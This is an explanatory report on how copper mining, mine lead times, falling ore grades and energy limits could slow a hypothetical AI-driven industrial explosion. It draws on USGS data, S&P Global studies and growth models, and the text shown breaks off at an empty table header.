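# Mining, materials and energy supply as limits on the speed of AI-driven industrial growth

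## How mineral and energy supply could limit the speed of growth

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of rapid, compounding growth in physical output that would begin once automated factories could build more automated factories. It presupposes full automation, meaning that AI and robots can do all the production work people now do, from driving excavators to assembling machine tools. Such factories would still need steel, copper, silicon and electricity. If mines, refineries and power stations could not multiply as fast as the factories they supply, growth would start later, run slower or stop sooner than if it depended only on how fast factories could copy themselves.

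### Why automated industry might compound

A manufacturer who doubles the number of machines today without finding twice as many workers ends up with idle machines, so there is little point in reinvesting most of industry's output in more industry. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that the US economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. Under full automation, factories can make the workers too. A complex that makes robots, machine tools and building materials can build a second complex, the two can build two more, and output grows in proportion to its size. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) described this loop in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, and estimated that the first doubling of robots and other machinery would take roughly a year. Binder later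 got a similar figure for physical output from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate a one-year doubling time in two ways. The first starts from US manufacturing, which each year adds about half as much value as its buildings and equipment are worth. If all of that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They shorten this to a year or less because they expect very capable AI to run the factories better. The second is based on how soon a robot pays for itself. A $100,000 robot that does the work of six labourers earning $40,000 a year each would earn back its price in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because the factories must also be built and rushed construction costs more, then cut it to about a year because AI would replace the human mental work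 that makes up part of the robot's price.

These are order-of-magnitude sketches, and in one place the note gives only "a few years". They also assume that the economy reinvests everything. In the discussion under *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its authors concedes that doublings would take five times as long if people kept reinvesting only a fifth of output. A bigger gap for materials supply is that the manufacturing ratio leaves out the mines and power stations that feed the factories. The capital in those mines and power stations would have to be copied too. Davidson and Hadshar discuss resources in a footnote, where they guess that shortages will not limit growth and call the matter an important area for further research.

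Many economists doubt that AI will speed up growth enough for mineral and energy supply to limit it. They expect AI to add a few percentage points of growth at best, as Binder acknowledges in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. The question of resource limits arises only if one assumes full automation.

### Ceilings, delays and rate limits

Limited resources could cap the size of an economy, delay its growth or make it grow more slowly. People who argue about scarcity often shift from one of these claims to another.

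An economy that runs on the sunlight reaching the Earth has a maximum size. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) compares the world's energy demand, 633 exajoules a year, with the sunlight that the Earth intercepts, about 5.5 million exajoules a year. The ratio is roughly 8,600, so such an economy could double its energy use only 13 times. That would take 13 years at one doubling a year, and over 400 years at the 2.1% average annual growth of 1964 to 2024. Fusion would not raise the limit very far, since all the energy ends up as heat that the planet has to radiate away. The paper sets the thermal limit at a surface temperature of 100 °C, though people would find much lower temperatures unacceptable.

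The amount of fuel in the ground limits total use, and compounding growth reaches that limit quickly. If demand starts at D a year and grows at a continuous rate g, a stock R lasts for (1/g) × ln(1 + gR/D) years. Nachtrieb and Smith list about 644,000 exajoules of coal, oil, gas and uranium. That would meet all of today's demand for a thousand years, but it would last only nine and a half years if demand doubled every year.

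A fixed construction time delays growth in supply but doesn't by itself limit how fast supply can grow afterwards. Suppose a copper mine takes three years to build, regardless of spending (real lead times, from discovery to first production, are much longer). An economy doubling every year would need eight times today's copper in three years. Supply could meet that demand if builders started seven new mines today for every one already working. Copper output would stay flat for three years and then rise eightfold. After that, new mines could open every year because builders would have started them three years earlier.

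Once growth is under way, builders who order mines ahead of need must pay for each year's mines out of an economy one-eighth the size of the one that will use them. Mine-building therefore takes up to eight times the share of output it would if mines could be built instantly. The economy can sustain this if mines make up a tiny share of investment, but in an industry that makes up a large share, long construction times start to slow growth.

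A rate limit caps the speed of every doubling and does not go away with time. Solar panels are the simplest example. A panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate the energy used to make it. If that is one year, and all the energy goes into making more panels, the fleet grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year and doubles in 0.69 years. If it were ten years, the fleet would take about seven years to double, and extra robots would not shorten that time. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder applies the same reasoning to every industry, so that each sector's payback time sets an upper bound on the growth rate of the whole economy.

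### From deposit to part

A deposit is a body of rock or brine in which geological processes have concentrated a metal far above its usual level. Rock worth mining is called ore, and the ore grade is the share of its mass that is the wanted metal. Nineteenth-century copper miners worked ores of 20% or more, according to Dollars & Sense's *Metal of the Past, Metal of the Future*. Large copper mines now commonly work ore below 1%. At a grade of 0.5%, each tonne of copper comes with 199 tonnes of other material.

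Most of that something else never leaves the mine site. A mill grinds the ore to powder and mixes it with water, and in froth flotation air bubbles carry the copper-bearing grains to the surface. The result is concentrate, usually 20 to 30% copper. A smelter melts the concentrate, drives off most of the impurities and casts the metal into slabs, or anodes. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026), the yearly statistics of the US Geological Survey, puts these anodes at 99.8% copper and about 390 kilograms each. That is still too impure for most wiring, so a refinery uses electric current to dissolve the anodes and plate the copper out again at better than 99.99%. Mills then roll and draw it into rod and wire, and the wire ends up wound into a motor. (Some ores take a shorter route, in which acid dissolves the copper out of the rock and current plates it straight out of the liquid.)

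A shortage can arise at any of these stages, even when mines produce enough. Flanagan (2026), in the Survey's chapter *Copper*, counts 26 US sites that recovered or processed mined copper, but only two primary smelters. Both smelters had planned maintenance in 2025, and US output of refined copper fell by an estimated 9%.

### Why reserves are not what is left

The Survey defines a resource as a concentration of material that is economically feasible to extract now or might become so. Geologists have specific evidence of the location, grade and quantity of identified resources, but only postulate that undiscovered resources exist. Reserves are the part of identified resources that companies could extract economically at the time of the estimate. Crustal abundance is an element's average share of the rock in the Earth's crust, whether or not it would be economical to extract.

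| Copper | Million tonnes | Years of 2025 mine output |
|---|---|---|
| Mined in 2025 | 23 | 1 |
| Mined in all of history | about 800 | 35 |
| Reserves | 980 | 43 |
| Identified resources, including reserves (2015) | 1,500 | 65 |
| Undiscovered resources (2015) | 3,500 | 150 |
| Whole continental crust | about 1.3 billion | 57 million |

The 43 years in the third row covers only copper reserves, which companies establish by drilling. Drilling costs money, and hardly anyone will pay today to establish reserves of copper for sale in 2090, so the figure doesn't predict when copper will run out. USGS compares reserves to a working inventory. In 1970 the world had copper reserves of about 280 million tonnes. Miners have since produced about 712 million tonnes, two and a half times that amount, and reserves have grown to 980 million.

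Governments label a mineral "critical" when they consider it economically important and at risk of supply disruption. The label does not measure how much of the mineral is left. For example, the United States added silicon, one of the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust, to its list in November 2025, along with copper.

At the other extreme, the total amount of metal in the Earth's crust is a poor guide to what mines can deliver. It makes supply look limitless, but extracting metal from ordinary rock could be very expensive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that enough solar panels to multiply the world's energy use a hundredfold would require 20 billion tonnes of copper. It compares this with 6.58 billion tonnes in deposits, but that total counts reserves twice and includes copper already mined; the correct figure is about 5 billion.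 The paper then considers ordinary rock, which is about 0.006% copper. Its tonnage for the crust is ten times too low, and correcting it strengthens the paper's case, since 20 billion tonnes is less than 0.002% of the copper in the crust. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, however, a reader reported a quick calculation in which extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy, though copper is far more common than either metal.

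### Stock and flow: doubling the world's copper

The speed of growth depends less on how much copper exists than on how fast it can be mined. The copper in today's wires, pipes, motors and transformers took more than a century to mine, and building a second set would require mining the same amount again.

About 800 million tonnes is a fair estimate of all the copper ever mined. Flanagan gives 600 million up to 2015, and ten more years at a little over 20 million a year bring the total just past 800 million. If anything, this is low, because USGS counts 712 million tonnes since 1970 alone. (A separate USGS page, *How much copper has been found in the world?*, still gives roughly 700 million for all of history, which cannot be right if miners have produced more than that since 1970.) Mine output was 23 million tonnes in 2025, the same as in 2024, and fell 1.1% in the first half of 2026, according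 to International Copper Study Group figures in Metal Radar's *Theme of the Day* (2026).

At today's output, doubling the stock would take about 35 years (800 divided by 23). Doubling it in one year would take about 35 times today's output, and doubling it again the next year would take about 70 times. Recycling cannot close this gap, because it reuses metal that is already part of the stock.

If mining capacity could itself double every year, starting now, miners would take 4.6 years to produce the first 800 million tonnes. The next doubling of the stock would take about a year and a half, the one after that 1.2 years, and later ones closer and closer to a year. The small flow from mines relative to the existing stock would therefore delay growth by a few years if mines can multiply as fast as factories, but would limit the rate of growth if they cannot.

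The example overstates how much copper is needed, because building construction takes 42% of the copper in US products and an economy focused on making machines has little reason to duplicate house wiring. But it also understates the difficulty, because it ignores where the copper would come from. All the copper in identified and undiscovered deposits, about 5 billion tonnes, would allow just under three doublings of the 800 million tonnes. After that, miners would be working rock that geologists do not now count as a resource.

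### Where optimists and sceptics part

Optimists argue that whatever makes factories multiply will make mines multiply too, since robots can drive haul trucks and an economy rich in machinery can spare some for digging. Davidson and Hadshar add that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or improved their mining methods. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong objected that land did hold people back for most of history, when populations grew until food ran short. Even if the optimists are right about the past, the historical record is decent evidence about the next tenfold expansion but weaker evidence about a thousandfold one, which yearly doubling would bring within ten years.

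Sceptics argue that the mining industry may struggle even with much slower growth. S&P Global, the data company, expects copper demand to rise from 28.4 million tonnes in 2025 to about 42 million in 2040, or 2.6% a year, and warns that supply could fall 10 million tonnes short. Simon, Cathles and colleagues (2026), in *The widening gap between copper supply and demand will have an impact*, also think miners are unlikely to dig copper fast enough in the short to medium term. Philibert and Arndt (2025) are more optimistic. They expect copper demand to grow at about the pace of recent decades and find reserves and resources ample for it, with only a small fall in ore grade. But they too are considering ordinary growth, and a yearly doubling is more than twenty times as fast.

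How much mining would limit growth depends on why it is slow. Optimists can accept nearly all of these figures, because they describe an industry that pays human wages, waits for permits and invests only when it expects a good price. If labour and machinery were abundant, they argue, companies could drill a thousand prospects at once and open the good ones together. Sceptics answer that some of the slowness is physical, because crews have to find a deposit before they can dig it, and poorer rock takes more energy and equipment per tonne whoever runs the mine. Binder replies that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a steep rise in its costs would do little to slow the wider economy. That reply works if extra spending produces extra metal soon enough.

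## From mineral discovery to production

A mine's lead time, from discovery to first commercial production, averages about 16 years. An economy that doubled every year would grow about 65,000-fold in that time, so a mine planned for today's demand would hardly matter by the time it opened. How much this slows an industrial explosion depends on how many of those years are spent on necessary work rather than on disputes, queues and waiting for a higher copper price.

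### Where the years go

A mine's lead time is counted from the discovery of a deposit, so it excludes the search. Geologists begin with maps, rock samples and airborne surveys, then drill where the readings look promising. The World Gold Council's *How gold is mined* estimates that this search takes one to ten years and that fewer than one in a thousand prospected sites becomes a productive mine.

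Crews then drill more holes, closer together, to learn the deposit's shape and grade. Engineers use the results in a feasibility study. According to the University of Arizona's *The Life Cycle of a Mine*, the study combines the production rate, operating costs, taxes and expected sale price into a rate of return, which the owners use to decide whether to continue. Construction starts only after they have permits and financing. Once a mine opens, output usually takes another year or more to reach its full level, a period miners call ramp-up.

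Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan (2024), in *Mine development times*, give average durations for 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023.

| Average years | Gold | Copper | Nickel | Zinc | All 127 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, exploration and studies | 11.9 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Reaching a construction decision | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Construction to start-up | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
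| Total | 15.2 | 16.2 | 17.5 | 15.8 | 15.7 |

Construction takes about a seventh of the total. The 12 years before it include a lot of drilling, but a company in a hurry can drill quickly. KoBold Metals, a Californian company that uses AI to look for ore, reports drilling 50,000 metres in 17 months at Mingomba, a copper deposit in Zambia. Adding 2.3 years for construction brings the physical work to a little under four years. That is a rough minimum for an ordinary mine, and probably too low, because earlier owners had already drilled at Mingomba. More rigs would help only up to a point, since geologists use the results from one hole to decide where to drill the next.

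Permits account for some of the rest. In an earlier analysis of the same 127 mines, Manalo (2023) puts permitting at seven to ten years in the United States and around two in Canada and Australia. On US federal land, a company first has to get its plan of operations accepted as complete, which often takes years. The government estimates that the environmental review then takes about four more. But in some places, most of the wait has other causes. The Eagle nickel and copper mine in Michigan got its permit just over a year after its feasibility study and still took 12 years from discovery to production. The 11 Canadian mines averaged 16 years despite Canada's shorter permitting.

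Owners also wait for prices and finance. A deposit that would lose money at today's price can sit undeveloped for decades. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines opened 12 years after its feasibility study ended, partly because its successive owners had trouble raising capital. The Bystrinskoye copper mine in Russia finished its feasibility study in 2011 and opened in 2018, after several delays in securing funds (Manalo, 2024). *From Commodity Discovery to Production* (Khan, Nguyen et al., 2016) found that a copper price upswing at the time of discovery can bring the start of production forward by two to three years in low-income countries.

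Full automation would shorten some of these delays more than others. Robots could drill around the clock, and a severe copper shortage would raise prices enough to end most of the waiting for finance. However cheap labour became, permits would still depend on what governments and local people are willing to accept.

### What the 16-year average measures

*From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), the July 2026 edition of S&P Global's yearly study, covers 232 mines and projects with an average lead time of 16 years. The 203 operating mines took 14 years on average. Manalo estimates an average of nearly 30 years for the 29 that have not opened, using estimated start dates where the owners have given none.

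The unopened projects raise the average by two years, but they are mostly slow ones, because faster projects found at the same time have already become mines. Their 30-year average is therefore not a forecast for a newly found deposit. The 14-year figure is too low, because it leaves out deposits that are still waiting and those that will never open. Ecuador licensed the Loma Larga gold project in June 2025 but revoked the licence that October after protests over water, which removed the project from the study.

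The average time to production can depend heavily on which mines are sampled. The three US mines among the 127 averaged 13 years, which made the United States look faster than Canada or Australia. When Bonakdarpour and colleagues added ten unopened US projects, the average rose to almost 29 years, the second longest in the world. They assumed that projects without a start date would open in 2030. Khan and colleagues used duration analysis, which is sounder because it counts the years an unopened project has already taken as a minimum, without guessing when it will open.

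### Resolution

One of the unopened projects, Resolution in Arizona, would mine one of the largest undeveloped copper deposits in the world. Its owners found the deposit in 1995. It lies under Oak Flat, which is sacred to the San Carlos Apache Tribe and other Native American groups. President Eisenhower had closed the land to mining in 1955. According to Agri-Pulse's *Forest Service completes land exchange for copper mine*, Congress ordered the government in 2014 to swap 2,422 acres of it for land the mining company owned elsewhere.

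The swap took another 12 years. Federal agencies issued permits and took them back, and in 2025 an appeals court temporarily blocked the swap. The court ruled for the project on 13 March 2026. Three days later, the Forest Service completed the swap and issued its final decision (USDA, 2026).

The company still needs state permits for water, air quality and tailings (the ground-up waste rock left after processing), and more lawsuits may follow. Langford, writing in the trade press, describes a two-year preparatory phase and says deep mines of this size typically need nearly a decade of construction and ramp-up after the final decision to invest. On that schedule, Resolution would reach full output around 2038. Production would start sooner, and an executive at Rio Tinto, one of the owners, has suggested the mid-2030s. As recently as April 2025, Manalo (2025), in *From 6 years to 18 years*,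 thought 2030 was possible.

The dispute over the land has taken up most of the 31 years since the discovery. Even if everyone had agreed in 1995, Resolution would have needed about a decade of construction and ramp-up, compared with the four years estimated above for an ordinary mine. Companies tend to mine the easiest deposits first, and many of the large deposits that remain are deep.

### Has mining really slowed down?

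S&P Global's recent editions report a steep rise in lead times. In the 2025 edition, mines that opened between 2020 and 2024 had taken 17.8 years, nearly three times as long as those that opened in the 1990s. If that were true, it would be bad news for anyone hoping to speed up mining.

Much of the rise comes from how the sample was chosen. The 2026 edition includes only mines discovered and opened since 1990, so a mine that opened in 1998 can have taken at most eight years from discovery to production, while one that opened in 2023 can have taken up to 33. This keeps the average short for mines that opened early in the period, even if nothing about mining has changed.

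To see how large the effect can be, suppose prospectors have always found deposits at a steady rate, and each deposit has always taken between 6 and 26 years to open, with every duration equally likely. The true average is then 16 years in every period. Leaving out all deposits found before 1990 gives the averages in the middle column.

| Year of opening | Average if lead times never changed | Average in S&P Global's sample |
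|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 7 years | about 6 years |
| 2005–09 | 12 years | 11 years |
| 2020–24 | 16 years | 18 years |

The sampling rule alone produces most of the reported rise. (The match shouldn't be taken too literally, because the 2025 edition mentions a few Russian deposits from the late 1980s, so its cut-off can't have been strict.)

The 2024 edition is a better guide because its sample includes mines discovered in the 1980s. Its average for 2005–09 is 12.7 years, two years longer than in the later sample, as one would expect from an earlier cut-off. The average still rises to 17.9 years for 2020–23, so lead times have likely grown by a few years since the late 2000s. Permits and finance probably explain part of the increase, but the earlier mines also opened during a commodity boom, when owners had good reason to hurry.

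### What a delay does to growth

Builders who order ahead have to pay out of a smaller economy, and a short formula gives the cost in growth. Suppose an economy's capital K produces enough each year to build aK of new capital. If the new capital started work at once, the economy would grow at the continuous rate a. If it starts work T years after the economy pays for it, then

dK/dt = a·K(t − T)

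At a steady growth rate g, the economy of T years ago was smaller by a factor of exp(−gT), so

g = a·exp(−gT)

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes the past economy smaller relative to the present one. Solving for g by trial with a = 0.8 a year, which is close to the estimates for full automation, gives the following.

| Delay T | Growth rate g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
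| None | 0.80 a year | 10 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 1.8 years |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years |
| 16 years | 0.12 | 5.8 years |
| 30 years | 0.08 | 8.9 years |

When the delay is long, better factories add little to growth. With a 16-year delay, doubling a to 1.6 raises growth only from 0.12 to 0.15 a year. Leaving a at 0.8 and halving the delay to eight years raises it to 0.18.

The formula behind the 16-year row treats all capital as if it were mines, so the row should not be read as a forecast. Mines are a small part of total capital, and factories, robots and power lines have much shorter delays. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* still arrives at a doubling time of about a year after allowing for construction lags, but those lags cover only building time, not the full lead time from discovery.

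Even for a mine, the formula needs the delay between paying for something and using it, and most of the money goes out during construction. Suppose a company spends 90% of a mine's cost about 1.2 years before opening, on average, and 10% on exploration ten years before. Each part of the cost then has to be weighted by how much the economy grew in the meantime:

g × (0.9·exp(1.2g) + 0.1·exp(10g)) = 0.8

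An economy made entirely of such mines would grow at about 0.28 a year, more than twice as fast as with a flat 16-year delay. Without the early spending, and with all of the cost falling 1.2 years ahead, it would grow at 0.46. Modest exploration spending can slow growth that much because an economy growing at 0.28 a year was only one-sixteenth as large ten years earlier.

Miners also wouldn't have to find new deposits first. Even if copper output doubled every year from now on, today's reserves would last almost five years, and all identified resources about five and a half. Explorers would have until then to find new deposits. In the meantime, the delay would come from permitting, designing and building mines.

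### How fast supply has grown when pushed

The average lead times mostly reflect companies under little pressure to move quickly. When governments or manufacturers have badly needed a metal, supply has sometimes grown much faster. These figures are rounded from US Geological Survey statistics.

| Case | Period | Yearly output, tonnes | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US magnesium | 1939–43 | 3,000 to 167,000 | about 170% | 8 months |
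| US aluminium | 1939–43 | 150,000 to 835,000 | 54% | 1.6 years |
| Indonesian mined nickel | 2020–23 | 0.77 to 2.03 million | 38% | 2.1 years |
| World lithium | 2016–24 | 38,000 to 240,000 | 26% | 3 years |
| Congolese copper | 2010–24 | 0.34 to 3.3 million | 18% | 4.3 years |
| Chinese steel | 2000–10 | 130 to 640 million | 17% | 4.3 years |

For four years, wartime magnesium production grew faster than the industrial explosion would require. The US government paid for most of the new plants and used the metal for aircraft and incendiary bombs. Producers didn't have to find deposits, because much of the magnesium came from seawater, brine and common rock such as dolomite. The industry also started very small. Even at its peak, it produced less than 1% of the tonnage that copper mines produce today, and output collapsed when the war ended.

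Aluminium production started from a larger base and still doubled about every 19 months. The government again paid for smelters, and the aluminium company Alcoa designed and ran many of them using a process that was then half a century old. Federal dams supplied much of the electricity. The ore came from known bauxite deposits in Arkansas and Suriname, where miners expanded existing operations.

The state also directed Indonesia's nickel boom, but in a different way. The government banned exports of raw nickel ore from 2020, and Chinese companies built smelters next to the mines, often with their own coal-fired power stations. The ore lies close to the surface, and geologists had known about it for decades. Lithium production grew more in response to prices. Australian companies expanded an old mine at Greenbushes and opened others on known deposits, while producers in Chile pumped more brine.

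China's steelmakers had state backing, cheap loans and a construction boom to supply. Much of their iron ore came from Australia and Brazil, where mining companies expanded production in districts they had worked for decades. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, companies developed a copper belt that miners had worked for a century. In *Mingomba*, Lester attributes this to a changed investment climate. Lester puts Congolese output in 2010 at about a million tonnes, well above the Survey's figure. Starting from that higher figure would reduce the calculated growth rate to about 8% a year.

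Neighbouring Zambia now aims to expand copper production faster, from 890,000 tonnes in 2025 to 3 million by 2031, or 22% growth a year. Peyper (2026) writes in *Zambia's 3m ton copper target remains a tall order* that this would take unprecedented growth and a great deal of capital.

None of these booms had to wait for prospectors to find a new mining district, so they are a fair guide only to the early years of an industrial explosion, when miners could work through known deposits. The larger cases also fall well short of yearly doubling. But all six industries depended on human workers, and only the wartime ones had anything like first priority for the economy's resources. For known deposits mined with automated labour and that kind of priority, aluminium's growth of 54% a year looks like a more reasonable starting guess than the 2 or 3% in ordinary copper forecasts.

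### What AI has changed so far

Mingomba is the best-known case of AI in mining, and press reports often present it as an AI discovery. Hill (2026), in *KoBold starts work on $2.3B Zambia copper mine*, writes that KoBold found the rich copper there after acquiring the project in December 2022. This appears to conflict with the announcement of the deal. TechTrends' *Kobold Investing $150 Million To Explore Zambian Copper Using AI* quotes a resource of 247 million tonnes of ore at 3.64% copper, which earlier exploration had defined. Lester attributes the same figures to an internal KoBold estimate.

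The earlier owners had done a lot of the work. According to Lester, a subsidiary of the South African company Anglovaal drilled the area in the late 1990s, and between 2019 and 2021 the geologists Jon Stacey and Elijah Mwelwa drilled four holes more than 1,500 metres deep. KoBold's software then put a century of exploration records onto a common set of coordinates and built a three-dimensional model of the rock. KoBold drilled where the model's predictions were least certain, instead of on a regular grid. In principle, this method needs fewer holes to provide the same information, but it isn't clear how many holes or months it saved at Mingomba.

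KoBold Metals' *Breaking Ground at Mingomba* (2026) contrasts the project with similar ones that take more than 15 years. The company started work there in late 2022, held its groundbreaking ceremony on 29 April 2026 and expects first output in the early 2030s, eight to ten years after it started. However, the lead time will be more than 30 years if counted from Anglovaal's drilling. According to Hill, KoBold began construction before finishing its engineering studies, which it expects to complete by early 2027. This overlap saves some time, but the company may have to redo some of the work if the studies reveal a problem.

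The rest of the schedule looks much like any other mine's. Kumwenda-Mtambo reported in *KoBold Metals targets early-2030s copper output at Zambia project* (March 2026) that the company was still seeking permits and discussing how to finance the mine, with shaft sinking due in early 2027. The ore lies about 1,700 metres down, in a district with some of the wettest underground mines in the world, so KoBold will need massive pumps. The company has never built a mine. It also hasn't decided where to smelt and refine the copper, and the railway meant to carry it still needs about 500 kilometres of new track.

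Elsewhere, AI has mostly helped geologists reread old records. Botswana Minerals says its software went through more than a gigabyte of reports, some over 50 years old, in days and found signs of copper in drill cores from searches for uranium and diamonds (allAfrica, *AI Helps Unlock Botswana's Hidden Copper Clues*, 2026). The next step is fieldwork. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, KoBold is using colonial-era drilling logs to look for lithium, but its geologists still walk through the bush with GPS units and tablets connected to the company's AI system (Whitehead, *KoBold's AI Is Reading Colonial-Era Drill Logs to Find Lithium*, 2026). In Nevada, Copper One Resources began drilling its first AI-designed hole at Majuba Hill in June 2026 (Mishra, *Copper One begins AI-designed drilling at Majuba Hill in Nevada*, 2026). These projects have produced clues and drilling targets, but it will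 be years before anyone knows whether they lead to more mines per hole drilled.

Automation has gone further in mines that are already open. Rio Tinto has used driverless haul trucks at its iron ore mines in Western Australia since 2008, and in May 2025 the Chinese power company Huaneng began using 100 driverless electric trucks at a coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Such trucks can run longer hours with fewer people on site. The same technology helps open a new mine sooner only where it helps remove the rock above the ore.

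AI has had little effect on permitting, finance, shaft sinking or ramp-up so far. Under full automation, robots could sink the shafts and AI could finish a feasibility study in days. AI could also draft an environmental impact statement overnight, but the agencies, the courts and the people who live near the mine would still need time to respond.

Money would be a smaller obstacle. Mingomba should produce 300,000 tonnes of copper a year, so doubling world output would take about 77 mines of its size. At $2.3 billion each, they would cost roughly $180 billion, less than 0.2% of annual world GDP. But Mingomba's ore contains several times as much copper per tonne as that of most large mines, and very few undeveloped deposits are as rich.

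## Falling ore grades and by-product metals

Mingomba's ore, at 3.6% copper, would have been rich even in 1900, when mines averaged about 2%. Miners have since worked through much of the best ore, and the average is now below 1%. An industrial explosion would use up the remaining grades in years instead of decades, and each new tonne of metal would take more rock, machinery and energy. Producers get some other metals, such as cobalt and gallium, almost entirely as by-products of copper, nickel or aluminium, so their supply depends on demand for those metals.

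### Why poorer ore costs more

If no copper is lost in processing, a mill grinds 100 tonnes of 1% ore to get a tonne of copper, or 200 tonnes of 0.5% ore. Trucks, crushers and flotation tanks handle twice as much of the poorer ore, so their energy use per tonne of copper roughly doubles. Smelting takes the same energy either way, because flotation turns both ores into much the same concentrate.

*The Ore Grade and Depth Influence on Copper Energy Inputs* (Koppelaar and Koppelaar, 2016) collects earlier estimates for each step. Marsden derived the figures below in 2008 from eight mines run by the American company Freeport-McMoRan. They are in megajoules per kilogram of copper (3.6 megajoules make a kilowatt-hour).

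| Step | 1% ore | 0.5% ore | 0.25% ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and crushing | 7 | 16 | 31 |
| Grinding | 6–11 | 12–21 | 24–42 |
| Flotation and waste disposal | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Smelting and refining | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 33–37 | 49–58 | 80–98 |

If smelting and refining take energy s per kilogram of copper, and digging and milling take r per kilogram of ore, then copper from ore of grade G takes

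E = s + r/G

When ore grade falls by 1% of its current value, the total energy needed per tonne of metal rises by 1% times the share of that energy used to handle rock. In Marsden's figures, that share is about half for ore with a grade of 1% and four-fifths for ore with a grade of 0.25%. The total therefore rises by about half when the grade falls from 1% to 0.5%, and comes closer to doubling with each further halving.

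Researchers often summarise this with a single exponent n, so that energy varies with grade G as 1/Gⁿ. With n = 1, halving the grade doubles the energy. *Renewable electricity producing technologies and metal depletion* (Fizaine and Court, 2015) estimated n = 0.60 across 34 metals, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78. But that estimate comes from comparing different metals, such as gold and iron, so it is little guide to how energy use changes as the ore grade of one metal falls. For copper alone, the paper found n = 0.86, using another team's life-cycle estimates. Both exponents include smelting, so the formula predicts values below 1.

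Koppelaar and Koppelaar looked only at mining and milling, using company reports from 28 copper operations. In their best fit, energy grows exponentially with 1/G, so the effective exponent n increases as grade falls, from 2.4 around 0.5% to 4 around 0.3%. For surface mines 300 metres deep, the fit gives 52 megajoules per kilogram at a grade of 0.5%, 95 at 0.4% and 255 at 0.3%. Energy rises faster than 1/G partly because poorer ores often have smaller mineral grains, so mills have to grind the ore finer to free them.

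The steep end of that curve is an extrapolation, since no surface mine in the sample used more than about 87 megajoules per kilogram. According to the International Copper Association, the Highland Valley mine in Canada was working 0.30% ore in 2012, down from 0.47% in 1988, and its owner has since won approval to extend the mine's life. The mine could hardly have kept operating if energy use rose that steeply below 0.5%.

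Grade had no measurable effect at mines that leach copper with acid, but the study left out the energy used to make the acid and other chemicals. It also dropped Konkola in Zambia as an outlier. Konkola's ore is 3% copper, yet the mine uses a great deal of energy because it pumps out about 400,000 cubic metres of water a day. Mingomba, in the same wet district, may turn out to be expensive for the same reason.

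### The mineralogical barrier

Atoms of similar size and charge can replace each other in a crystal. Lead makes up about 0.001% of the Earth's crust, and even rock with twenty times that much contains no lead mineral, because the lead atoms have replaced potassium in mica and feldspar. Skinner (1979) argued in *Earth resources* that nearly all of the world's copper, zinc, tin and other scarce metals is held in common rock as substitute atoms like these. Separate grains of a copper mineral form only where an unusual process has concentrated the metal, usually to about 0.1% or more.

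Flotation can separate grains but not single atoms, so below the threshold a miner would have to break the rock down chemically. Skinner called this step the mineralogical barrier. Iron, aluminium, silicon, magnesium and titanium have no such barrier because they are common enough to form their own minerals in ordinary rock.

| Source of copper | Grade | Energy, megajoules per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphide ore, the usual kind | 0.7% | 120 |
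| Sulphide ore | 0.1% | 580 |
| Common rock | 0.1% | 5,700 |
| Common rock | 0.01% | 56,000 |

By Skinner's estimates, extracting copper from common rock takes ten times as much energy as extracting it from sulphide ore of the same grade, because of the difference in chemistry. Common rock also contains much less copper. With both effects included, copper from 0.01% rock takes about 100 times as much energy as copper from the poorest sulphide ore, and 460 times as much as copper from 0.7% ore. These ratios fit the jump of 100 to 1,000 times that Binder quotes in *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

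Skinner estimated these figures by taking the energy needed to extract aluminium oxide from clay and scaling it to mica containing traces of copper, which he admitted was a long extrapolation. A cruder method gives a similar answer. The blog Bountiful Energy (2017) quotes an estimate by Bardi that breaking rock down into atoms takes about 10 megajoules per kilogram, which is a little under twice Skinner's figure at the same copper content. Even on Skinner's lower estimate, getting today's copper output from average crustal rock would take more than three times the world's present energy use.

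The idea has survived partly because copper mines still work ore well above 0.1% copper, so nobody has had to test it. Skinner expected rich deposits of many metals to run out within a century. Nearly half that time has passed, and copper reserves are larger than when he wrote. He also didn't know how much copper the richest large bodies of common rock contain, only that it was below 0.1%, so the gap between ore and ordinary rock may be less sharp than his diagrams suggest.

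Nickel mining in Indonesia is a partial test of this barrier. Weathering has concentrated nickel to around 1% in the country's laterites, but most of it sits inside other minerals, where flotation can't separate it, so processors have to smelt the whole ore or dissolve it in acid. Production boomed anyway, and Indonesia now supplies about 60% of the world's nickel. Industry can evidently process such ore when the grade is high, so the low grade of ordinary rock is the harder part of the barrier.

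The barrier may also be further away than official resource estimates imply. Skinner thought that 0.001% to 0.01% of a scarce metal in the crust sits in ore minerals. For copper, that would be 13 to 130 billion tonnes, compared with about 5 billion in the deposits the US Geological Survey counts. However, much of the additional copper would be too deep to mine.

### Copper at two, five and ten times today's economy

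An appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much more capital mines would need per tonne of metal as the economy grew. Binder notes that the appendices had heavy AI assistance and are less polished than the main text. For copper, Binder scales up the total mined so far in proportion to the economy, uses an estimate of how much copper exists at each grade to find the grade of the next ore, and assumes capital per tonne varies inversely with ore grade (1/G). The exponents above are for energy, so applying the rule to capital is a further assumption.

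| Economy | Copper mined in total, million tonnes | Grade of the next ore | Multiplier, starting from 0.5% | Multiplier, starting from 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
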